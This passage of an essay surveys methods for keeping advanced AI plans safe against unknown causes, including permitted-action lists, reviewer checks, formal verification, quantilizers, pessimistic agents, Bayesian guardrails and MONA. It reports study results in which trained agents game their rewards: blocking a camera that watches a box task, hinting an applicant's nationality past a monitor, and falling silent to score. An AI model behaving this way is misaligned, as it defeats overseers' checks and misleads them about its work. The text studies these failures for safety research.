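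Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that an AI could learn the boundary from the patches. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so next time it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The robot could instead infer from what these patches have in common that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong also hopes that an AI given enough patches of different kinds could infer rules quite distant from those patches, such as not imprisoning small children.

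This is easier to imagine now than when Armstrong proposed it, because language models capture what people mean by a vase or by harm. "Don't break vases" is also a simpler rule than a list of colours, and learning systems often settle on simple rules. But the simplest rule can be wrong. If people press a button to reward the AI, the rule "do whatever gets the button pressed" fits every example at least as well as "do what people want", and may be simpler. Armstrong asks whether an AI could learn from patches without also learning to manipulate whoever writes them.

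An AI can also know the rule and still break it, as did the models that exploited their tasks despite instructions not to. Or it may never find the rule, just as KataGo never learned the general idea from its examples of the ring attack.

Even an AI that generalised perfectly would have only people's patches to generalise from. People write a patch when they recognise something as bad or likely to turn out badly. The doctors in Panama would never have written one against bowls of water under hospital beds, and their patches for other dangers wouldn't have shown that standing water spread yellow fever. An AI that knew about the mosquitoes could apply a general rule against harming patients to the bowls, but the patients' protection would then depend on the AI's own knowledge and its willingness to use it. The doctors couldn't have checked whether it had used that knowledge.

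### Permitting only listed plans

Arbital recommends listing permitted plans instead of forbidden ones. Designers approve certain kinds of plan and certain ways of achieving the goal, and the agent may do nothing else. The principal in Auster and Pavoni's economic model makes the same choice.

In the example with a million plans, suppose the designers check 1,000 harmless plans and permit only those. The agent then can't use any of the 100 harmful plans, including the ones nobody has thought of. But it also can't use the other 998,900 harmless plans, some of which would have been better than anything on the list, so the designers' ignorance reduces the agent's performance rather than its safety. This is the main drawback of permitted lists, because people build capable agents largely to get plans they couldn't have thought of themselves.

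Developers can reduce this drawback by making the entries broader, but broad entries bring back the original problem. "Send an email" is one entry, but it covers every possible message to anyone, including the DNA order in *AGI Ruin* and any number of frauds. A designer who permits it has approved sending email in general without checking the messages. "Send one of these 20 replies to a customer who has just written to us" is narrow enough to check. Even then, the designers have probably considered each action only by itself, while an agent that chooses ten actions in a row from 100 permitted ones, in any order and with repeats allowed, has 100^10, or 10^20, possible sequences.

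A permitted list provides some protection even against the strong kind. An agent that knows how to build something its designers would not understand can't do so if its only permitted actions are 20 fixed replies. The designers don't need to know how the thing works to rule it out. The list fails when a permitted action does harm through a cause the designers don't know about, because they approved the action using a faulty model that didn't predict the harm. The agent may do this unintentionally, but an agent that intended the harm could choose permitted actions that cause it.

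A device can also appear to follow a list of permitted actions when it actually follows a list of forbidden ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes several near-term projects, including machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens. The makers of such a machine could prove that it refuses every DNA sequence on a list of known dangers, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. A machine that made only sequences from an approved collection would avoid this gap, but researchers could not use it to make new sequences.

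### What reviewers catch and what they pass

Human review keeps more of the agent's usefulness, because people don't have to think of a plan to approve it. By definition, reviewers can correctly judge any plan of the weak kind once they have an exact description. If the imaginary AI had been required to submit its plans, a reviewer would have rejected the heroin advertisements.

The reviewers need the whole plan and enough time to check it. Krenn and his supervisor took days to understand the ten-dimensional state, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the attack on shortened AES was correct. If an agent proposed a plan as hard to check as that attack every day, about 30 pairs of reviewers would have to work full time to keep up. Under pressure, they would probably start approving plans that merely looked reasonable, and plans of the weak kind would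 get through.

More time doesn't help reviewers with strong uncontainability. They predict what a plan will do using what they know. If the harm comes through a cause they don't know, they will miss it and pass the plan, even if the agent has described every step honestly.

A stricter rule, under which reviewers could approve a plan only if they understood why every part of it was there, would help somewhat. It would stop anything that looked like a pointless box of pipes. It would also have stopped Thompson's circuit, since no engineer could have explained the unconnected cells. But people would lose every benefit that depends on causes they don't know, such as the air conditioner. The rule also fails when a part has a familiar purpose as well as an unknown effect. A panel of doctors in Panama could have explained that the bed legs should stand in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the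 bowls did keep them away.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

How much people should rely on reviewing an AI's plans depends partly on an old dispute about whether checking a plan is much easier than thinking of it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky holds that no AI output could be both powerful enough to prevent the later creation of a dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check first. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, he argues, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. He points out that people couldn't guarantee they had foreseen every effect even if the plan came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

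Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in June 2022 that this claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, people find it far easier to check a result than to produce one. He thought this would also apply to an AI's contributions to alignment research, which people could then use to make later systems safer.

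Christiano is right that in many cases checking a solution is easier than finding it. A locksmith may need an hour to open a safe, but anyone can see when the door is open. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a short program can check a proof that took years to find.

But people usually check whether something works, while a safety reviewer has to check whether it does harm. Researchers can confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure by measuring one effect, but to confirm that it's harmless, they have to consider every effect it might have on every kind of patient. Checking is therefore easier than inventing by a much smaller margin when the question is safety rather than success. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, sat in public code for 27 years before anyone noticed it.

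Engineers also check most inventions by trying them out. This works very well when failures do little damage, even if nobody knows what causes them, but some plans can't be tried safely. The problem is worse if a plan's author wants to mislead the reviewers, because the author can choose, from all the plans that would succeed, the one whose harm is hardest to see. Christiano's evidence comes mostly from honest colleagues whose work people could test.

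The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of uncontainability to expect. Christiano's argument is convincing for weakly uncontainable plans that people can test in parts, which probably include most research. Yudkowsky's is convincing for a single irreversible plan whose author knows about causes that the reviewers don't. Neither argument establishes how much of what people want from advanced AI falls into each group.

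### A proof about every action

Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues propose to replace lists and reviewers with a mathematical guarantee. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works inside. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

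*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of a car's automatic emergency brake. The engineers define a set S of known safe states, which include the positions and movements of nearby cars and cyclists. They then try to prove that activating the brake in any state in S leaves the car in a state also in S, written EB(S) ⊆ S. One such proof can cover billions of situations that nobody has listed or imagined, so this kind of guarantee still holds under weak uncontainability.

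The weak point of the example is the word "known". Rueß and Burton note that a road is an open environment, which engineers can't specify completely, and that a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. If the engineers' model leaves out such reflections, a car might brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, with a lorry close behind it. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would apply only to roads without such reflections.

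This is the main criticism of guaranteed safe AI. A proof is only as good as its model, and the world may be too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers.

The first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is proven safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, that is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. But nobody can measure how often a model fails from unknown causes. ε also has to hold for the steps this agent will choose. If a model is wrong about one plan in a million, and the agent scores best by following that plan, the average error rate is no more reassuring than the list that was 95% complete.

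Second, they argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the results reliably, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the AI's designers could have such a model. A plan is strongly uncontainable when the AI's model contains something the designers' model lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to narrow this gap by having AI help to write the world model in a form that experts can inspect. If that worked, an unknown regularity would appear as a line in the model, and the experts could test it before they relied on the proof. A strongly uncontainable plan would then become at worst weakly uncontainable. However, experts can find a false rule in a model more easily than they can notice a missing one.

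The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to critics who prefer testing, since testers also assume that future conditions will resemble the tests. It's less persuasive about unknown causes, because engineers can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making. For example, a bridge designer might never think to write down the assumption that wind won't make the deck twist.

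Even so, models have clearly made engineering safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, however, an advanced planner can search for options its designers left out of the model.

### Allowing for effects without knowing their causes

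A proof can still hold when a cause is unknown, if the model's assumptions are conservative enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers who can't predict what a person or another complex system will do should model a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them.

Rowhammer is a disturbance between neighbouring rows of computer memory that can flip bits. An ordinary model assumes that memory keeps its contents until the program writes to it, so a proof in that model fails on the real chip. Engineers in 2010 who had never heard of Rowhammer could instead have assumed that any one bit might flip at any moment for any reason. A program they proved safe under that assumption would have survived any attack that flipped only one bit, even though their model included the flip but not its cause.

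Such caution makes guarantees harder to prove. If the model allows any number of bits to flip, almost no program is provably safe, because the flips could turn it into a different program. Likewise, if the model allows an AI's users to do anything after reading its answer, no answer is provably harmless. Designers therefore have to exclude some effects to prove anything useful, and an unknown cause may produce one of the effects they excluded.

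The most ambitious version of the programme would derive world models from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think present theories are completely accurate in some domains, so a proof could require the system to stay within those domains. They acknowledge that the calculations would be immense, and that even with perfect physics, designers would not know whether a given molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

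### What the proofs of 2026 cover

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, even simple guarantees about software took a lot of specialised human work. They hoped that AI could take over most of it, and by late 2026 it had. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

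The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned 239 of these tests into mathematical claims. Each claim is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test program finishes normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs it found.

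The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Fuzz testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them, but one proof covers them all. As long as the input and the computer fit the proof's model, no attacker can get round it with an input that nobody thought of. This is a very strong defence against the flaws that AI systems were finding in 2026, nearly all of which were of the weak kind.

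The proofs cover only particular entry points, so a flaw elsewhere in a library may remain. They model a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't automatically apply to them. The proofs also show only that a library finishes without crashing. It could still answer every question wrongly or send its user's password to a stranger.

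Other teams have extended the method to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a processor type that is harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves much richer properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The team's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

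That is 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but people have to read the trusted lines carefully. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the definitions, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the proof checker itself are all hard to verify, and that a mistake in any of them could invalidate the result. A proof makes a claim about every case, whereas a bug report needs to show only one failure. Keles would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, model and assumptions.

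Strong uncontainability affects this part, and faster proof writing doesn't help with it. All three projects concern the computer and the program running on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for guarantees about household robots and medical advice, which would require a model that includes homes, bodies and people. The 2026 results make it much more likely that AI could write the proofs for such systems, but they give little evidence about whether anyone could write the models.

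Physical causes can defeat a proof even inside a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and cite a review of Rowhammer. They propose using models based on physics to prove properties of each component, from sensors and memory to processors, and building components that reveal tampering. This would deal with Rowhammer now that engineers understand it. In 2010, when nobody was looking for disturbance between memory rows, it would have worked only if the engineers' physical model was detailed enough to include that effect anyway.

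## Guarantees that do not need a list of plans

In the example with a million plans, the list of bans failed because the agent always took the highest-scoring plan that remained. Instead of lengthening the list, designers could try to change how the agent chooses and learns, or look for limits that no plan can exceed. These methods replace the list with some other assumption, which may not hold for causes that nobody knows about.

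### Choosing at random from the better plans

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the quantilizer, an agent devised by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of choosing, such as asking people to do the task. It ranks the plans by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it behaves more like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan.

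The safety guarantee takes three steps to derive.

1. Let D(p) be the base probability of plan p. The plans that the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1.
2. The agent therefore picks any plan p with a probability of D(p)/q if it kept p and 0 if it didn't, which is never more than D(p)/q.
3. Let c(p) be the harm that plan p does, which is zero or more. The agent's expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times c(p). This is at most the sum of D(p)c(p)/q, or the base's expected harm divided by q.

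In the earlier example of a million plans, the 100 harmful plans score highest. If the base picks among all million with equal probability, it does harm once in 10,000 tries on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,000 plans, which include all 100 harmful ones, so it does harm once in 100 tries. This equals the limit from the derivation, 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan would do harm every time.

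The derivation does not use a description of the harm or its cause. If people doing a job in the ordinary way would set off some unknown chemical reaction once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer would set it off at most once in 100, even if nobody could have listed the reaction or recognised the danger in a plan that caused it. The guarantee therefore holds under both kinds of uncontainability, provided the base is as safe as the designers think.

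The same arithmetic limits how often a quantilizer chooses brilliant plans. With human play as its base and q = 0.01, it would choose AlphaGo's Move 37 at most 1% of the time, because a person would choose that move only 1 time in 10,000. *when to use quantilization*, a forum essay, restates Taylor's proof that a quantilizer has the highest expected score of any agent that keeps the guarantee. An agent loses the guarantee if it makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, because all the hidden harm might lie in that plan.

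*Another view of quantilizers* derives the same agent from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone tries to maximise it. Suppose the designers know only that their score doesn't overrate plans by much on average across the base. If they want a rule that works even when the errors fall where they do the most damage, the best rule is a quantilizer, or doing nothing if a quantilizer can't guarantee a good result.

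### Where quantilizers break down

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent acts many times. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual actions in a row, and people take each one 1 time in 100. They would complete the sequence once in ten billion tries. If an agent quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01, the unusual action may fill the whole top 1% every time, in which case the agent is certain to take all five.

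The designers could instead quantilize whole five-step plans, which restores the original guarantee for the sequence. But the agent then loses most of its advantage over the base. If success also takes five actions, each of which people choose only 1% of the time, about nine in ten of the plans in the top 1% will contain just one of those actions.

Designers also have to count harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose half the plans in the base each save 100 people through an unknown effect, and the other half each kill 100 people. The base looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the deadly half. *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

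The hardest part is knowing how safe the base is. The doctors in Panama routinely put bowls of water under hospital beds, so a quantilizer that started from their behaviour would have bred mosquitoes too. Rare harms are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a base does harm less than once in 10,000 tries, designers need about 30,000 tries without harm, and they must be able to notice harm when it happens.

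### When the trusted base is itself a model

In practice, the base would probably be a machine that has learned to imitate people, and it might give a harmful action a higher probability than people do. Suppose people would take some disastrous action once in a billion tries, but an imitator that was never trained on the situation gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the people would take the action at most once in ten million tries, but one based on the imitator might take it once in 100.

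Developers of language models already use a method related to quantilization. When they train a model with rewards, they penalise it for moving too far from a base model that predicts human text. They measure this distance in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Picking from the top fraction q of a base distribution moves an agent ln(1/q) nats away from it, so 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000.

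In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested what an agent can do within such a budget. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral also served as the base, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

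With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. Later ones used little, because a model assigns a higher probability to an empty line after several others. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

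A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that better imitation would not solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and initially gives simpler ones more probability. When something happens for the first time, the imitator still gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour within a modest budget, however much data the imitator already has. The result assumes that the behaviour with the highest reward is also simple to describe, an assumption the experiment didn't test.

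### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Other designs make the agent more cautious when it has such doubts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many world models and updates its confidence in each as evidence comes in. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until they account for more than a fraction β of its total confidence. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts.

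Suppose an agent is choosing how to cool a house. The figures below are invented, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World model | Confidence | Reward from a compressor | Reward from a wind tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressors cool very well | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Compressors cool fairly well | 9% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Compressors leak a deadly gas | 1% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the compressor because the compressor's worst reward in them is 0.8. With β = 0.995, it must also consider the third model, which lowers the compressor's worst reward to 0, so the agent builds the wind tower.

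An agent this cautious might never try anything, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if that estimate beats its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if every option of its own has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor: if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

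The main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. For any such event within certain limits of complexity, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it. They don't have to describe the event, know that it is possible or understand how it might happen.

The proof relies on a "doom model" (not Cohen and Hutter's term), which matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before the event therefore can't favor the true model over the doom model. If β is high enough to keep the doom model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent will then choose a plan with a better worst case or, if there is none, ask the mentor.

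The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the agent's initial confidence in the true model and c is its initial confidence in the doom model as a fraction of w. Suppose w is 1% and the doom model starts out a thousand times less likely than the true one. To keep the risk to at most 1%, the designers need a β of 0.9999999, so the agent may ignore only a ten-millionth of its total confidence. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take all the actions for a period, which would raise the agent's confidence in the true model and allow a lower β.

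The theorem covers both weakly and strongly uncontainable plans, because the doom model doesn't need to explain *why* the event ends badly. But it protects people only from new events. An agent that took over from the doctors in Panama would find bowls of water already under the beds, and might keep filling them. Every action is also new in some respect, if only because nobody has taken it at exactly this time on this date. A higher β extends the guarantee to more complicated events, but the agent is then willing to do less by itself.

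The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by including every model that a computer can run within given limits on time and memory, but nobody has a practical way to calculate with so many. They acknowledge that the agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. A simple set is much more likely to leave out the true world, especially if that world contains an unknown cause.

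Cohen and colleagues use similar pessimism to repair the learned base. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. If one plausible model gives a harmful action a chance of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero, and the agent cannot take it under any finite KL budget. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. This restores the guarantee relative to the real people, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently either.

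### A ceiling on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a separate guardrail that blocks another agent's actions if they look too dangerous. The guardrail could serve as the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, using many competing theories instead of a single world model.

Suppose a panel of doctors in Panama thinks there is a 90% chance that bad air spreads yellow fever, a 9% chance that dirty bedding does and a 1% chance that mosquitoes do. Bowls of water are harmless under the first two theories but have an 80% chance of causing an outbreak under the third. If the panel averages its theories, it puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.8% and probably approves the bowls. If it goes by the most alarming theory that is still plausible, it puts the risk at 80% and rejects them.

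The guardrail counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory always remains in the set of plausible theories with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the real risk can't exceed the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts. If the true theory started at 1%, designers who want 95% confidence must set α below 0.0005.

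This works for unlisted plans because the guardrail assesses each action as it comes up. It can also work for plans of the strong kind, since the designers don't have to believe the true theory or even know that the machine considers it. But the machine does have to consider it. If nobody on the panel had thought of mosquitoes, the average and the worst case would both have been zero.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if it paid out too much. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

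They also tried a guardrail that was given the true theory. Even then, there were many explosions when the guardrail allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of an explosion, so a limit on each action can leave a large total risk. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to keep the guardrail from being far too cautious, how to find the alarming theories quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning where the guardrail's estimates are wrong.

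### Approving one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point, whether or not anyone can see how. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose to remove this dependence on later rewards with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent gets a reward for the immediate result of each step, plus a reward for how useful an overseer expects the step to be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect the reward for that step.

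They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first two, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that did badly on better tests | A lower measured score, but better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries that hinted at the nationality, and decisions that used the hints | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
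| Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in both boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and the task was designed so that nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low and warned that the English applicant had very little money to spare. It then approved or rejected the loan based on the tone of its own summary. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

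*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the contrast in the third task using the original study's published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and the MONA agent in none. But the original overseer knew in advance exactly which moves would help. When the follow-up study used an overseer that had to learn this, the best version still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The follow-up used short pilot runs, and the agent seems to have learned too little rather than found a new way to cheat.

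Under MONA, an overseer's failure to recognise a strongly uncontainable plan stops the agent from learning it, whereas the same failure would make a human reviewer pass a harmful scheme. Suppose an agent could build an air conditioner in ten steps, but its overseer has never heard of a compressor. An ordinary agent that stumbled on the full sequence would be rewarded when the room became cold, and would learn to repeat all ten steps. Under MONA, the overseer sees no use in the first length of pipe and doesn't approve it, so the agent doesn't learn to start.

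This removes good plans along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make something like Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised people. They recommend the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer assess, not for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered detectable and limited.

The protection also has gaps. An approved step may do harm through an unknown cause, as the bowls of water did, although the harm would give the agent no reason to prefer that step. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that simply contained the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to keep the steps small enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues can't say how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

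A single step could also be a message to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. If human psychology contains regularities that nobody has described, one message might be enough to exploit them. The proof also covers only what this training rewards. An agent that already has aims from earlier training may still pursue them over many steps.

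The overseer must not base approval on real results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a seemingly harmless shortcut. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the agent earned approval if that decision was right. The agent soon went back to hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary. A better-informed overseer can cause a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to judge each summary, traders might notice the hidden hint, expect a high score and bid up the price, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

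### Keeping the search narrow

Designers could limit what the agent thinks about instead of changing what it learns from. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky argues that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later AIs from destroying the world. By "least dangerous" he means the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking, which may not be the one whose physical actions look safest. A large construction project that uses only routine engineering could be safer than a quiet plan that requires the AI to predict in detail how people will react.

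Yudkowsky considers it dangerous for an AI to search every domain for a way to reach a goal. He suggests that most of its searches should stay within one domain, and that searches across all domains should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check its results. A robotic driver built this way would consider steering and braking, but could not decide to run a hedge fund and hire a chauffeur unless its programmers had allowed the wider search.

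This would remove many unlisted plans and give reviewers more time for each of the rest, but they would still miss causes that nobody knows about.

A narrow search can still find solutions that rely on unknown causes. Thompson's genetic algorithm searched only the settings of one chip, yet it exploited effects outside the digital model because it scored every circuit on real hardware.

Designers who want to keep unknown causes out should therefore pay attention to how the agent evaluates plans as well as which plans it may consider. If the agent scores plans only in a model that people wrote, it can't favour a plan for an effect that the model leaves out. The plan may still have such an effect, but only by accident. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful in this way, and the harm is unrelated to the score, the chance that the agent chooses a harmful plan is also about 1 in 10,000.

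That last condition is doubtful, because an agent that searches for high scores tends to find the cases where the model's scores are too high. Suppose the designers' model overrates one bridge in 1,000 because it omits the effect of wind, and those bridges look cheap because they lack the bracing that wind requires. A search for the cheapest safe bridge will probably choose one of them, so an agent with no knowledge of wind would select a design that wind will destroy. An agent whose simulator is a neural network may also find loopholes in the network, as the agent in the imitation of Doom did when it put out fireballs.

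### Limits that follow from physical law

The designers of the cooled house tried to find a limit that applies to every plan by checking the plans on their list. A physical law can sometimes give them such a limit directly, because every plan must obey the law.

Energy conservation is the simplest case. Suppose a machine's only energy source is a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour. The machine can get at most that much energy from the battery, enough to lift a tonne about 370 metres. This limit holds however many plans there are, whoever thought of them, and even if they use causes that nobody understands, as long as those causes conserve energy.

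Thermodynamics sets a similar limit for cooling. If it is 35°C outdoors and 20°C indoors, each kilowatt-hour of work can move at most about 19.5 kilowatt-hours of heat out of the house. This limit applies to every refrigerator anyone will ever invent. A 10th-century householder who knew this law but had never heard of a compressor could have worked out that the law allows a house to be much colder than the stream, but not how to make it that cold.

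Such a limit is useful only if the law is true, the designers have counted every input, and the harm depends on the quantity the law restricts. Energy conservation easily meets the first condition. People have tested it in a huge variety of circumstances, so a plan that broke it would need a far more surprising discovery than one that used an unknown enzyme or a weakness in a memory chip.

Counting everything is harder. The limit on cooling applies to heat that a machine moves by doing work, but a wind tower or water evaporating into dry air can cool a house without a power supply, so limiting the electricity would not limit either of them. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere faced the same difficulty.

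The most common problem is relevance, because an agent can stay within a limit and still cause harm. A small amount of energy can release a much larger amount stored elsewhere. A burning match gives off roughly a thousand joules, less than a three-thousandth of what the battery holds, and can start a forest fire. Similarly, a signal from Mars takes at least about three minutes to reach Earth, but that delay doesn't protect us if an agent there has already left instructions with someone here.

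Limits on computation have the same weakness. At room temperature, a computer must use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it erases a bit, so a kilowatt-hour is enough for about 10²⁷ erasures. A 128-bit secret key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a computer erased one bit for each guess, it would need hundreds of billions of kilowatt-hours to try them all, though a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less. But the energy requirement restricts only attackers who try every key. The attack on HAWK, for example, avoided most of the expected work by using a hidden symmetry.

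Limiting a physical resource such as energy is most useful when the harm requires a lot of that resource. A robot with a small battery and no other energy source can't lift a car to the top of a skyscraper, whatever program it runs. But the same battery could supply the energy to send a text message that persuades someone to open a locked door, and no known law of physics limits how persuasive a message can be.
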